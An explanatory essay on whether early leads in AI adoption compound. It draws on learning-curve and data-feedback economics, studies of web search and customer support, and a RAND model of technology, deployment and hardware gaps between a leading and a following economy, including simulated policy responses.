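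Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a gradual AI takeoff could produce a decisive lead. He started from the prediction that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Military technology changed so fast in the industrial era that he thought a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At AI's faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough.

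Kokotajlo argued that a project can stay ahead of every rival while producing only a small part of the world's innovations. In his simple model, each project can use all public innovations plus the ones it keeps secret, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with. He was answering critics who said that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster during a takeoff, he did not expect leaks to speed up as much. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He saw at least a 30 percent chance that some project would gain the ability to take over the world in such a takeoff.

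In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo writes that he had earlier confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. If all projects keep their ideas secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its advantage in time does not. Similarly, two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart move further apart in metres but stay three seconds apart.

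If most new ideas are public, the leader's advantage in time shrinks as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo supposes that the leading project discovers 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public sources, which speed up its rivals equally. Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold speed-up would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

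Alder faces the same problem. Suppose it is 30 units of know-how ahead and both firms gain 10 units a year, so its lead is three years. If better models then let both firms gain 100 units a year, the same 30 units are a lead of less than four months. The ratio between the two firms' stocks of know-how also falls towards 1, as it does with a head start.

Kokotajlo still thinks that a short lead could be decisive if a project kept it, and that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably be far enough ahead. His correction is a strong objection to relying on leads that depend on shared progress, but a much weaker one when most of the improvement comes from the leader's own work. For an AI adopter, the important quantity is therefore the share of its improvement that comes from its own data and experience rather than from suppliers'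 better models.

### Telling the cases apart in data

The same lead can look large or small depending on the unit. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Both can be right, because several months of progress may move a test score by only a few percent.

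Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that since January 2026 the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. If progress doubled in speed, a gap that stayed at four months would grow to about 16 points, while a gap that stayed at 8 points would shrink to two months. A study of whether a lead is growing should therefore report the gap in both time and capability.

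For firms and countries, the ratio of leader to follower is a better guide to the kind of lead than the difference between them, which can grow even while the follower catches up in percentage terms. A ratio that falls steadily towards 1 suggests a head start. A rising ratio is harder to interpret because it could reflect either a compounding lead or a constant lag while growth is accelerating.

One way to test for a constant lag is to compare the leader with its own past. If a follower is ten years behind on the same path, the ratio between them today should equal the factor by which the leader grew over the last ten years, and it should stop rising within ten years of the leader's growth rate levelling off. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, which is compatible with a roughly constant lag.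 This does not show whether the gap in economic value is growing, and it concerns the models themselves, while Alder's lead is in using them.

Even a ratio that keeps rising does not show that the leader's stock causes its faster growth, because well-managed firms probably adopt AI early and would have grown faster anyway. A better test would use firms that got the same AI system at different times for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a supplier's region-by-region rollout. Once all the firms have the system and conditions are steady, the percentage growth rate of know-how should be lower in the early firms than in the late ones if the early firms had only a head start, equal if the lag is constant and growth is steady, and higher if the lead compounds.

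Followers can also fall behind because of their own weaknesses. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compared two models of catch-up. In the first, from Nelson and Phelps, every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader, so the ratio of the leader's productivity to the follower's becomes constant. In the second, a follower that is very far behind absorbs little new technology, and if its people have too little schooling, the ratio grows without limit. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated an equation that allows for both models, using TFP growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the data favoured the second.

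They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimate came from the same data. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the threshold, which had risen slightly to 1.95 years. On these estimates, most of the countries at risk could avoid falling further behind by educating their people, even though the United States was still advancing. Clean records and trained staff may matter for AI adopters as schooling did for these countries, so a test for compounding should compare leaders with followers that already have both.

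## Learning by doing and data feedback

Premise 2, the claim that those who have more know-how add to it faster, needs a mechanism, and economists have studied two candidates. In learning by doing, accumulated experience of making or using a product lowers its cost or raises its quality. In a data feedback loop, use produces data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. Alder could benefit from both, because its staff get better at running the quoting system and each quote they correct gives the system another example to follow.

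### The learning curve

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described the learning curve in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936). He found that the labour cost of an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time a factory doubled the total number it had built. Later researchers found similar curves for many other products. The usual formula is

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

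where b sets how fast costs fall. If each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, b is about 0.32. The second plane then costs 80 percent as much as the first, the fourth 64 percent and the eighth 51 percent.

Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, built this regularity into a theory of economic growth. He measured experience by an economy's cumulative investment, because the people who build and use each new machine face new problems. He also cited psychologists' experiments showing that people who repeat the same problem soon stop improving much, so steady improvement requires problems that keep changing.

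Suppose Alder started three years before Birch, both write the same number of quotes every year, and each doubling of experience cuts the cost of a quote by 20 percent. The table sets Birch's cost after its first year at 100.

| Birch's experience | Alder's experience | Birch's cost | Alder's cost | Alder's cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years | 100 | 64 | 36% |
| 3 years | 6 years | 70 | 56 | 20% |
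| 9 years | 12 years | 49 | 45 | 9% |
| 27 years | 30 years | 35 | 33 | 3% |

Alder starts with four times Birch's experience. Eight years later it has only a third more, and most of its cost advantage has gone. Birch's costs fall faster than Alder's every year, which is the opposite of premise 2.

Experience compounds only if lower costs win Alder more business. Suppose Alder has twice Birch's experience and therefore 20 percent lower costs. If it sells exactly twice as much as Birch each year, it keeps twice Birch's experience and the cost gap stays at 20 percent. The gap widens only if the lower costs bring Alder more than twice Birch's sales. In general, for the gap to widen, each 1 percent of cost advantage has to raise Alder's sales relative to Birch's by more than about 3 percent (1/b).

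Buyers of a standard product such as memory chips may react that strongly to price. But Alder has learned to write quotes cheaply, and quotes are a small part of a distributor's costs. If they make up 5 percent of those costs, a 20 percent saving on quotes cuts total costs by 1 percent, and that 1 percent would have to double Alder's sales relative to Birch's. Learning compounds more easily where AI does most of the work that customers pay for, or where it improves something they notice, such as how soon a quote arrives.

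### How fast experience fades

The formula gives a plane built ten years ago as much weight as one built yesterday. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) tested this on American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War. Many yards built nearly the same ship, so the researchers could compare them month by month while letting older output count for less. Their estimates imply that a yard lost about a quarter of its experience every month, so only about 3 percent would remain after a year without production.

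That rate is probably too high. Peter Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, reexamined the shipyards with better data and estimated that they lost about 4 to 6 percent of their experience a month, which would leave roughly half after a year.

In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), C. Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. The labour per plane fell at first but rose again when production slowed in the 1970s. A standard learning curve cannot explain this rise, because cumulative output never falls. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 39 percent of its experience a year, close to the 40 percent that Corrado and colleagues assumed for firm-specific resources. Experience with the original TriStar also carried over only partly to a later version.

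At that rate, a firm with steady output would never hold more than about 2.6 years' worth of experience, however long it had been in business. On a 20 percent learning curve, its costs would be 26 percent below those of a newcomer of the same size after the newcomer's first year, but only 8 percent below after the third. Forgetting makes an early start less valuable, but it increases the advantage of a larger current market share, since a rival that loses orders also loses skill.

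Some of the gains that researchers credit to experience also come from investment. Jovanovic (1995) notes that measured gains range from a few percentage points in some individual tasks to tenfold in group work such as assembling airframes. Much of these gains may reflect costly investment when a process is new, such as training workers, assigning extra engineers and getting equipment to run properly. In an earlier study of the Liberty yards, Thompson found that allowing for investment in equipment cut the estimated learning effect by about half.

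Birch has to wait for improvement if it comes only from years of production, but can pay for it at the start if it comes from engineers and training. Jovanovic still concludes that learning by doing matters a lot, based on the number of real-world cases and experiments.

### Where experience is stored and how far it spreads

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed a car assembly plant as it started building new models. Defects per car fell by about 70 percent in the first eight weeks. When a second shift started, its defect rate was close to the first shift's rate at that point, although the new workers had not gone through the same weeks of mistakes. Workers were an important channel for learning, but Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the knowledge became part of the plant, which had systems for measuring problems and correcting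 the process.

Such knowledge remains when people leave, so a plant of this kind should lose knowledge more slowly than one that relies on its workers' memories. The same should be true of Alder if it records every correction in its agents' rules.

Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994) made the best-known measurement of how far experience spreads between firms. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* covers seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20 percent each time experience doubled. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip as from one made by another firm.

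Spillovers weaken a leader's cost advantage because each firm's rivals together have made far more chips than it has. Suppose a firm has made 10 percent of all the chips of some generation, and each chip made by another firm adds a third as much experience as one of its own. Its effective experience is then 10 + 90/3 = 40. A rival that has made 20 percent has 20 + 80/3 = 47. The rival has produced twice as much but has only 17 percent more effective experience, so its costs are about 5 percent lower, rather than the 20 percent lower they would be without spillovers.

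Irwin and Klenow also found that firms learned as much from foreign producers as from domestic ones, and that experience with one generation of chips usually helped little with the next. The first finding is some evidence against premise 5, since know-how about chips spread no more easily at home than abroad. But the chip industry is only one case, and its firms made nearly identical products. Distributors differ more from one another, so Birch may learn less from watching Alder. However, the two rent their AI from the same few suppliers, which can carry lessons between them.

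### Returns to data

A firm can store, copy and sell data, unlike production experience. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) analyses firms that use data to predict the best way to run their business, which changes over time. The less accurate a firm's prediction, the worse its product. Each sale yields some data about the best method, so a firm that sells more predicts better.

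In the simplest version,

expected quality = A − 1/Ω − u

where A is the quality a firm would achieve with perfect foresight, u is the loss from events that no data can predict, and Ω (omega) is the firm's stock of knowledge, measured by how precise its forecasts are. Doubling Ω from 1 to 2 raises quality by 0.5. The next doubling adds 0.25 and the one after that 0.125. No amount of data can raise quality above A − u.

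A firm with very little data can nevertheless have increasing returns. Its guesses are poor, which makes its product poor, so it produces little and learns little. As its guesses improve, producing more becomes profitable, and data arrive faster. Under certain conditions, including low adjustment costs and strong demand, the firm's stock of knowledge therefore follows an S-shaped path, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Premise 2 holds only on the lower part of the S.

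In the model, pioneers also have an advantage over a lone latecomer. When all firms start with little data, good products are scarce and prices are high, which encourages everyone to produce and learn. A newcomer that faces data-rich rivals gets lower prices, grows more slowly, and can remain stuck at the bottom of the S-curve. It can escape by buying data or selling at a loss to generate its own. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it made large profits. Followers that cannot finance early losses are therefore most at risk of getting stuck.

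Data lose value as the thing they predict changes, and the share lost rises with the size of the stock. In the model the yearly loss is

1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω)

where ρ (rho) measures how persistent conditions are and σ² (sigma squared) how much they shift from year to year. Suppose ρ is 1 and σ² is 0.1. A firm with a stock of 1 loses 9 percent of it in a year without new data, while a firm with a stock of 10 loses half. A change in the market hurts the better-informed firm more because it had more precise knowledge to lose. This is a force against compounding that the equation for machines, with its fixed rate of depreciation, leaves out.

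Research and development is the exception. If a firm uses data to find lasting improvements, this year's gain adds to last year's and growth can continue indefinitely. If Alder has a data stock of 4 and Birch has 2, Alder's product improves by 0.25 more than Birch's every year, so the gap in quality keeps widening. But if both firms gather data, the gap widens more and more slowly. At stocks of 40 and 20, Alder's product improves by only 0.025 more a year.

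Most of Alder's corrected quotes help it predict what a customer will accept, so they have diminishing returns. An AI developer that uses customer data to design its next model is closer to being an exception to this pattern.

### Competing for data

Farboodi and Veldkamp assume many small firms that take prices as given. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, instead model an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price. Each product has a basic value plus a value from learning, which rises with past sales up to a ceiling. A firm may sell below cost because winning customers now brings data that improve its product later.

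The firm that wins the customers in one period wins them in every later period, and its advantage grows as it learns, as proponents of the feedback loop describe. But the firm that starts with more data may not be the one that wins, because an entrant can afford a bigger discount if its product improves faster or can eventually become better.

Suppose the two products are otherwise equal. The incumbent's learning is worth 10 a year to customers and has reached its ceiling. The entrant's learning starts at 0 and would gain 3 a year up to a ceiling of 12. If both firms value next year's income at 5 percent less than this year's, the entrant's future learning is worth an average of 10.6 a year, and it wins at once even though its product is still worse. If they value it at 10 percent less, the average is 9.3 and the incumbent wins. An early adopter with a lot of data on an old system could lose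 this way to a follower with a better system.

When an incumbent and an entrant have the same S-shaped learning curve, the incumbent's advantage depends on how much the technology has already improved. Before either product has improved, anything that moves both firms closer to the point where data begin to improve their products helps the incumbent. Once both products are improving, anything that moves the firms closer to the curve's upper limit helps the entrant, because the incumbent has fewer years left to benefit from its lead.

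Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning across users from learning about one user. Google Maps predicts traffic from all its drivers, while a Nest thermostat learns the habits of one household. The thermostat's owner would lose that learning by switching brands, and the loss grows with use.

Alder is a user in this sense. If its AI supplier learns from all distributors, Birch benefits too. Agents that learn only about Alder give Birch nothing, but they tie Alder to the supplier. In the model, the winning firm keeps all the value its learning adds beyond what its rival can offer, so the supplier could capture much of the gain from Alder's data. Alder is better placed if it holds the corrections and test cases itself and can take them to another model.

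Many executives' belief that customer data give a firm an unbeatable advantage is "usually wrong", writes Hagiu in an article quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*. In the models, data may or may not give such an advantage. Whether they do in practice depends on how steep learning curves are and how strongly customers respond to a better product.

### Evidence from retail and web search

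*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) examined Amazon's sales forecasts. A retailer gets more data by selling more products or by selling each one for longer. In theory, forecast errors should shrink with the square root of each. Amazon's forecasts did improve with a longer sales history, but having more products made essentially no difference.

Amazon's breadth therefore gave it little advantage in forecasting, and the advantage from a longer history should fade. At the theoretical rate, going from one year of sales data to four halves the error, while going from nine years to 12 reduces it by only 13 percent. Bajari and colleagues also found that forecasts improved over time for reasons other than the amount of data, which suggests better methods, and a follower can adopt those without Amazon's history.

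Web search is the standard example of a data feedback loop, and Google has about 90 percent of the world market. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested both halves of the loop. To see whether data improve the product, they took 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's Bing and measured how often people clicked on the top result over the following year. The kind of person who searches for a term can change over time, so they counted only changes in clicks that came from changes in the top result.

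Each doubling of past searches for a term raised the click rate by roughly half a percentage point. If Bing had Google's data, its average click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative because it needs strong assumptions, but two earlier studies of search data found effects of roughly similar size. Bing is also already large. A newcomer with a thousandth of the leader's data would be ten doublings behind and face a more serious handicap of about five percentage points.

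The other half of the loop, in which better results attract more users, appears weaker still. In an experiment with 2,354 internet users, Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to try Bing and reversed the order of Bing's results for part of that group. Bing's market share was 3.4 percentage points lower among those who saw the reversed results. The difference could be due to chance, although the data cannot exclude a loss of up to 9 points. In a simulation that combines the estimates for both halves of the loop, Google's share of American desktop searches stays at 88.9 percent when it has to give Bing access to its search and click data.

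Google's lead has lasted anyway, for reasons that have little to do with these data. Of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, a third kept it when they could choose freely, and most of those said it was better than they had expected. If every user paid attention, knew the quality of both search engines and could switch at no cost, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent, but most people would still prefer Google. Habit and default settings can protect a leader even when more data barely improves its product. Alder might similarly keep customers who never think to ask Birch for a quote.

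### Learning among AI users

People may also get better at using AI with practice. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users in a sample of conversations from February 2026. The company argued that if people learn to use AI effectively by experimenting, the benefits of early adoption may reinforce themselves.

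Conversations by the longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. These users might bring easier or more suitable tasks, so Anthropic also compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as the financial analysis of a particular company. The difference fell to about 3 points, or about 4 points after also controlling for the model, the country and the type of use. Longer-standing users were also more likely to work through a task with Claude in several rounds and less likely to hand it over entirely.

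The measure of success is weak because Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Experienced users may write clearer requests and show their satisfaction more plainly, which could affect Claude's judgement as well as the actual result.

Selection is a bigger problem. People who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Suppose half of all new users succeed 70 percent of the time, the other half succeed 50 percent of the time, and nobody improves. The average for new users is 60 percent. If four-fifths of the less successful half leave within six months, the average among the remaining users is 67 percent. That 7-point gap is larger than the one Anthropic found, even though nobody learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects to separate them from learning as it gathers data over a longer period.

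Even a pure learning effect of 4 points would not establish premise 2. New users would presumably gain the same 4 points after six months of use, as Birch catches up on the learning curve. A compounding lead would require people with two years of practice to improve faster than people with one. Anthropic's comparison puts everyone with more than six months in a single group, so it cannot show whether this happens.

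A better design follows the same people before and after they get the technology. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), does this for about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies and was trained partly on the conversations of the company's best agents. Productivity rose by about 15 percent on average, with much larger gains for new and less skilled agents and little for the most experienced. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Agents who had used the assistant also learned from it, since they kept some of their improvement when the system was down.

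For these agents, AI narrowed the advantage of experience. A follower could use such a tool to bring its staff up to standard quickly, which counts against premise 2. But the assistant had learned from the employer's own records. A rival with no comparable records, or with a supplier that does not share such lessons, would have to gather the experience more slowly.

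## A model of when a lead grows

Taken separately, learning by doing and data feedback usually level off. A lead could still grow if several moderate effects reinforced one another, with wider use improving the AI, better AI spreading further, and the extra income paying for more chips. In a model for RAND, Tobias Sytsma works out how strong these effects would have to be for this to happen.

Sytsma uses the term decisive economic advantage for a regime in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The term refers only to resources. A country with this advantage may be unable or unwilling to coerce others, so it does not necessarily have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

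### Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and follows the gaps between them:

- The technology gap, Δx, is the leader's advantage in how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI system does the work.
- The deployment gap, Δz, is its advantage in how much AI labour it has put to work.
- The hardware gap, Δh, is its advantage in the chips, data centres and power that run the AI.

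All gaps are in logarithms. A gap of 0.1 is a lead of about 10 percent, 0.69 is a twofold lead and 4.6 is a hundredfold lead. Once the initial head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × Δz

change in Δz = ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh)

change in Δh = μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The three λ (lambda) terms are rates of catch-up, and they are normally negative because followers copy technology, adopt AI and build their own data centres. β (beta) measures learning, the extra technology that a lead in deployment brings each year. ρ (rho) measures uptake, the extra deployment that better technology brings. μ (mu) measures how much of an income gap, Δy, turns into extra hardware. The τ (tau) term slows deployment only when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, because the leader then lacks the machines to run more AI. During the head start, each equation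 also includes a constant that favours the leader.

At Alder, β would be how much the quoting system improves with extra use, and ρ would be how much more the staff use it once it improves.

If investors quickly supply the leader with more machines and buildings, the income gap equals Δx + Δz. If capital adjusts slowly, the gap is at first only 70 percent of that sum and reaches the full amount over several years. With enough hardware, slow capital only delays the widening of the income gap.

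### When deployment is enough

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader somehow keeps a deployment gap of 1. The technology gap then grows until the yearly gain from learning, β, equals the yearly loss to catch-up, which happens at a gap of β divided by the size of λx. A technology gap of 1 likewise supports a deployment gap of ρ divided by the size of λz. Going once round the loop therefore turns a deployment gap of 1 into one of βρ/(λxλz). The lead grows if this is more than 1:

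β × ρ > λx × λz

This is the deployment test. It can be met without AI that improves itself, and even if followers are catching up in both technology and deployment the whole time.

The threshold is low if catch-up is slow. If each gap would halve in five years on its own, both λs are about −0.14 and their product is about 0.02. The product of β and ρ would exceed that if both were 0.15. At those values, a 10 percent lead in either deployment or technology adds about 1.5 percent a year to the lead in the other.

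Passing the test says little about speed, however. With β and ρ at 0.15, the gap would take about 60 years to double.

### When hardware is scarce

An economy learns only from the AI it actually runs. If hardware is the limit, the hardware gap therefore takes the place of the deployment gap in the technology equation, and ρ drops out of the loop. The leader can now widen its lead only by spending its extra income on hardware. With fast capital, the condition becomes

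β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

This is the hardware test. The bracketed term is the rate at which followers catch up in hardware, minus the part the leader offsets by reinvesting.

In RAND's "stable gap" example, the two tests give opposite results. All three catch-up rates are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The last column below shows what happens if the leader starts with a gap of 0.25 in each variable, which makes it 65 percent richer than the follower.

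| Hardware | Feedback | Catch-up | Result | Leader's income relative to follower's after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | βρ = 0.08 | λxλz = 0.0225 | Diverges | About 1,500 times |
| Scarce | βμ = 0.010 | λx(λh + μ) = 0.015 | Converges | 1.43 times |

In this example, deployment soon outgrows hardware, so the second row applies. The lead then fades by about 2 percent a year and takes over 30 years to halve. The lead is durable, but it never compounds and does not count as a decisive economic advantage.

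A shortage of hardware protects the follower here, but it can also protect the leader. If μ were 0.08 instead of 0.05, feedback would be 0.016, which exceeds the catch-up term of 0.0105, so the leader's spending on data centres would widen the gap indefinitely.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random, each equally likely within its range.

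| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Catch-up in technology, or self-reinforcement if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 | Obsolescence of R&D; estimates for AI that automates AI research |
| λz | Catch-up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh | Catch-up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip plants and data centres |
| μ | Income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Today's cloud spending, up to wartime mobilisation |
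| β | Learning | 0 to 1 | None |
| ρ | Uptake | 0 to 1 | None |

A positive λx means that better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

The head start ranged from 3 to 24 months across runs, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. In every combination, 20 to 24 percent of the runs converged. Another 39 to 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share that converged, which follows from the equations because neither test depends on how far ahead the leader starts.

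Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware. Only 2 reached it through deployment alone, because hardware soon limits a fast-growing deployment gap. RAND's summary gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

The 96 percent partly reflects how often the simulation assumed self-reinforcement. The range for λx makes it positive in about 62 percent of draws, or roughly 2,500 runs. Almost four-fifths of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so.

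The remaining 28 percent of runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap. At year 20, the leader in these runs was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. An average head start of three months would already make the leader almost that much richer, so most of these leads can have grown very little. They still count as decisive economic advantages under the model's mathematical criterion, which requires only that a small gap would eventually grow, but a 30 percent lead after two decades does not fit the verbal definition, under which the follower can no longer restore the balance.

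### Acting early or late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, restarted each at the point where the leader was five times as rich as the follower, and applied one of two policies for the remaining years.

"Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supply chains it needs to expand. At medium strength it cuts β and μ by a fifth, tightens the hardware limit and speeds up catch-up in technology and hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. It cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and speeds up catch-up in deployment. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

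| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The hardware test explains why containment did so poorly. When hardware is scarce, ρ and λz no longer affect whether the lead grows, so most of the policy has no effect on the loop. In Sytsma's example of very strong feedback, with β at 0.9, μ at 0.1 and catch-up rates of −0.2, the log gap eventually grows by about 15 percent a year when hardware is scarce. Medium containment lowers that to 14 percent and medium denial to less than 6 percent.

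Neither policy had much effect on self-reinforcing technology, but this result depends on how large the policies are. λx averages 0.25 in the draws where it is positive, and medium denial lowers it by only 0.04, so technology nearly always remains self-reinforcing.

Strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases if it began early and in 12 percent if it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that a policy's timing matters more than its strength. The other cases support this less well, because in them strong denial worked about equally well at any of the early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it was three times as effective as weak denial.

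The model also leaves out the most obvious reason to act early, which is that a follower that has fallen far behind would have less money and influence with which to slow the leader down. Its equations are linear on either side of the hardware limit, so a policy changes the gap's growth rate by the same amount whether the leader is twice or ten times as rich as the follower. Early action helps in the simulations because a small gap has to grow more to become hundredfold by year 20.

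### Learning and uptake

Sytsma says the ranges for β and ρ have no empirical basis. He chose them to cover everything from no feedback to very strong feedback. The product of β and ρ averages 0.25. With his ranges for catch-up, λxλz is at most 0.108 when both rates are negative, so about two-thirds of the draws for β and ρ pass the deployment test whatever the catch-up rates are. The share of simulations that diverge therefore cannot serve as a probability.

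Learning curves suggest a much lower β. On a 20 percent learning curve, a lasting 1 percent lead in experience lowers cost by about 0.32 percent. The equivalent quantity in the model is roughly β divided by the size of λx, so with a five-year half-life β would be about 0.045, less than a tenth of the average draw. The deployment test would then require ρ above 0.43. With scarce hardware, μ would have to be slightly above 0.1, which is higher than the figure for wartime mobilisation at the top of Sytsma's range.

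His catch-up rates may also be too slow for Alder's kind of know-how. Corrado and colleagues assume that firm-specific resources depreciate by 40 percent a year, which corresponds to a λx of −0.51, well outside the simulated range. If deployment gaps still halve every five years, the threshold for βρ rises from 0.02 to 0.07.

### Self-reinforcing technology

The upper limit of 0.5 for λx rests on several assumptions. Recent software progress in AI has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, that half of the extra growth matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of that after others copy what they can. Multiplying the extra growth of 4.2 a year by the two fractions gives about 0.5. Some evidence supports the half, but the quarter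 is a guess. If the leader kept a tenth instead, the limit would be about 0.2.

Several economists have tried to answer a separate question, whether AI progress will sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that it will only if one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that one point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive within six years in a simulated economy that fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts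 the chance that better software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 percent.

These estimates make self-reinforcing technology a serious possibility, but they measure the speed of progress rather than the gap, which λx describes. If both sides improve in the same way, the gap widens by itself only if progress accelerates enough to more than offset copying. The gains must also reach the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms but not at most other valuable work. That could give one developer a large lead in AI research while adding little to its country's income.

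### Human labour and catch-up

The model assumes that AI can do everything a worker can do. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix, and the effect of a deployment gap then shrinks roughly in proportion to AI's share of effective labour. If AI supplied a third of that labour, feedback through deployment would be about a third as strong, so βρ would have to be about three times as large for the lead to grow. Divergence is still possible in an economy that depends mostly on people, but it is considerably harder to reach than in the simulations.

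In Sytsma's equations, catch-up also stays at the same percentage rate however wide the gap becomes. In the Nelson-Phelps model, by contrast, a follower improves faster the further behind it is. Suppose β and ρ are both 0.3, hardware is plentiful and small gaps would halve in five years. In Sytsma's equations, the lead grows without limit. With the Nelson-Phelps rule for technology and deployment, the lead stops growing when the leader is about 15 times as rich as the follower, or just under four times as rich if β and ρ are 0.2. Sytsma acknowledges that this kind of catch-up would make divergence less common and replace unlimited gaps with very large but finite ones.

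He also describes the linear equations as an approximation around a reference point. They are most believable when the gap between the two economies is small, and much less so when it is a hundredfold. The model leaves out trade, alliances and institutional responses, which might slow the leader before the gap gets that large. Catch-up could also weaken as the gap grows, as Benhabib and Spiegel found for countries with very little schooling, and a constant rate would then overstate how fast the follower catches up.

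### The hardware loop

The largest present gap is in hardware. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China but is only a few months ahead in research. A leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this could make the American developer's research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI.

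A large hardware gap can have causes other than reinvested income. American export controls have limited what China can buy, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. A follower with access to investment or government support could therefore build data centres before it earns much from AI. But if investors favour the leader, it could turn its lead into hardware faster than its income alone would allow.

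The value of the extra hardware depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with developers on a fixed budget, who still benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap between them eventually disappears if performance has an upper limit, such as 100 percent correct answers, but it can last or grow if there is no limit.

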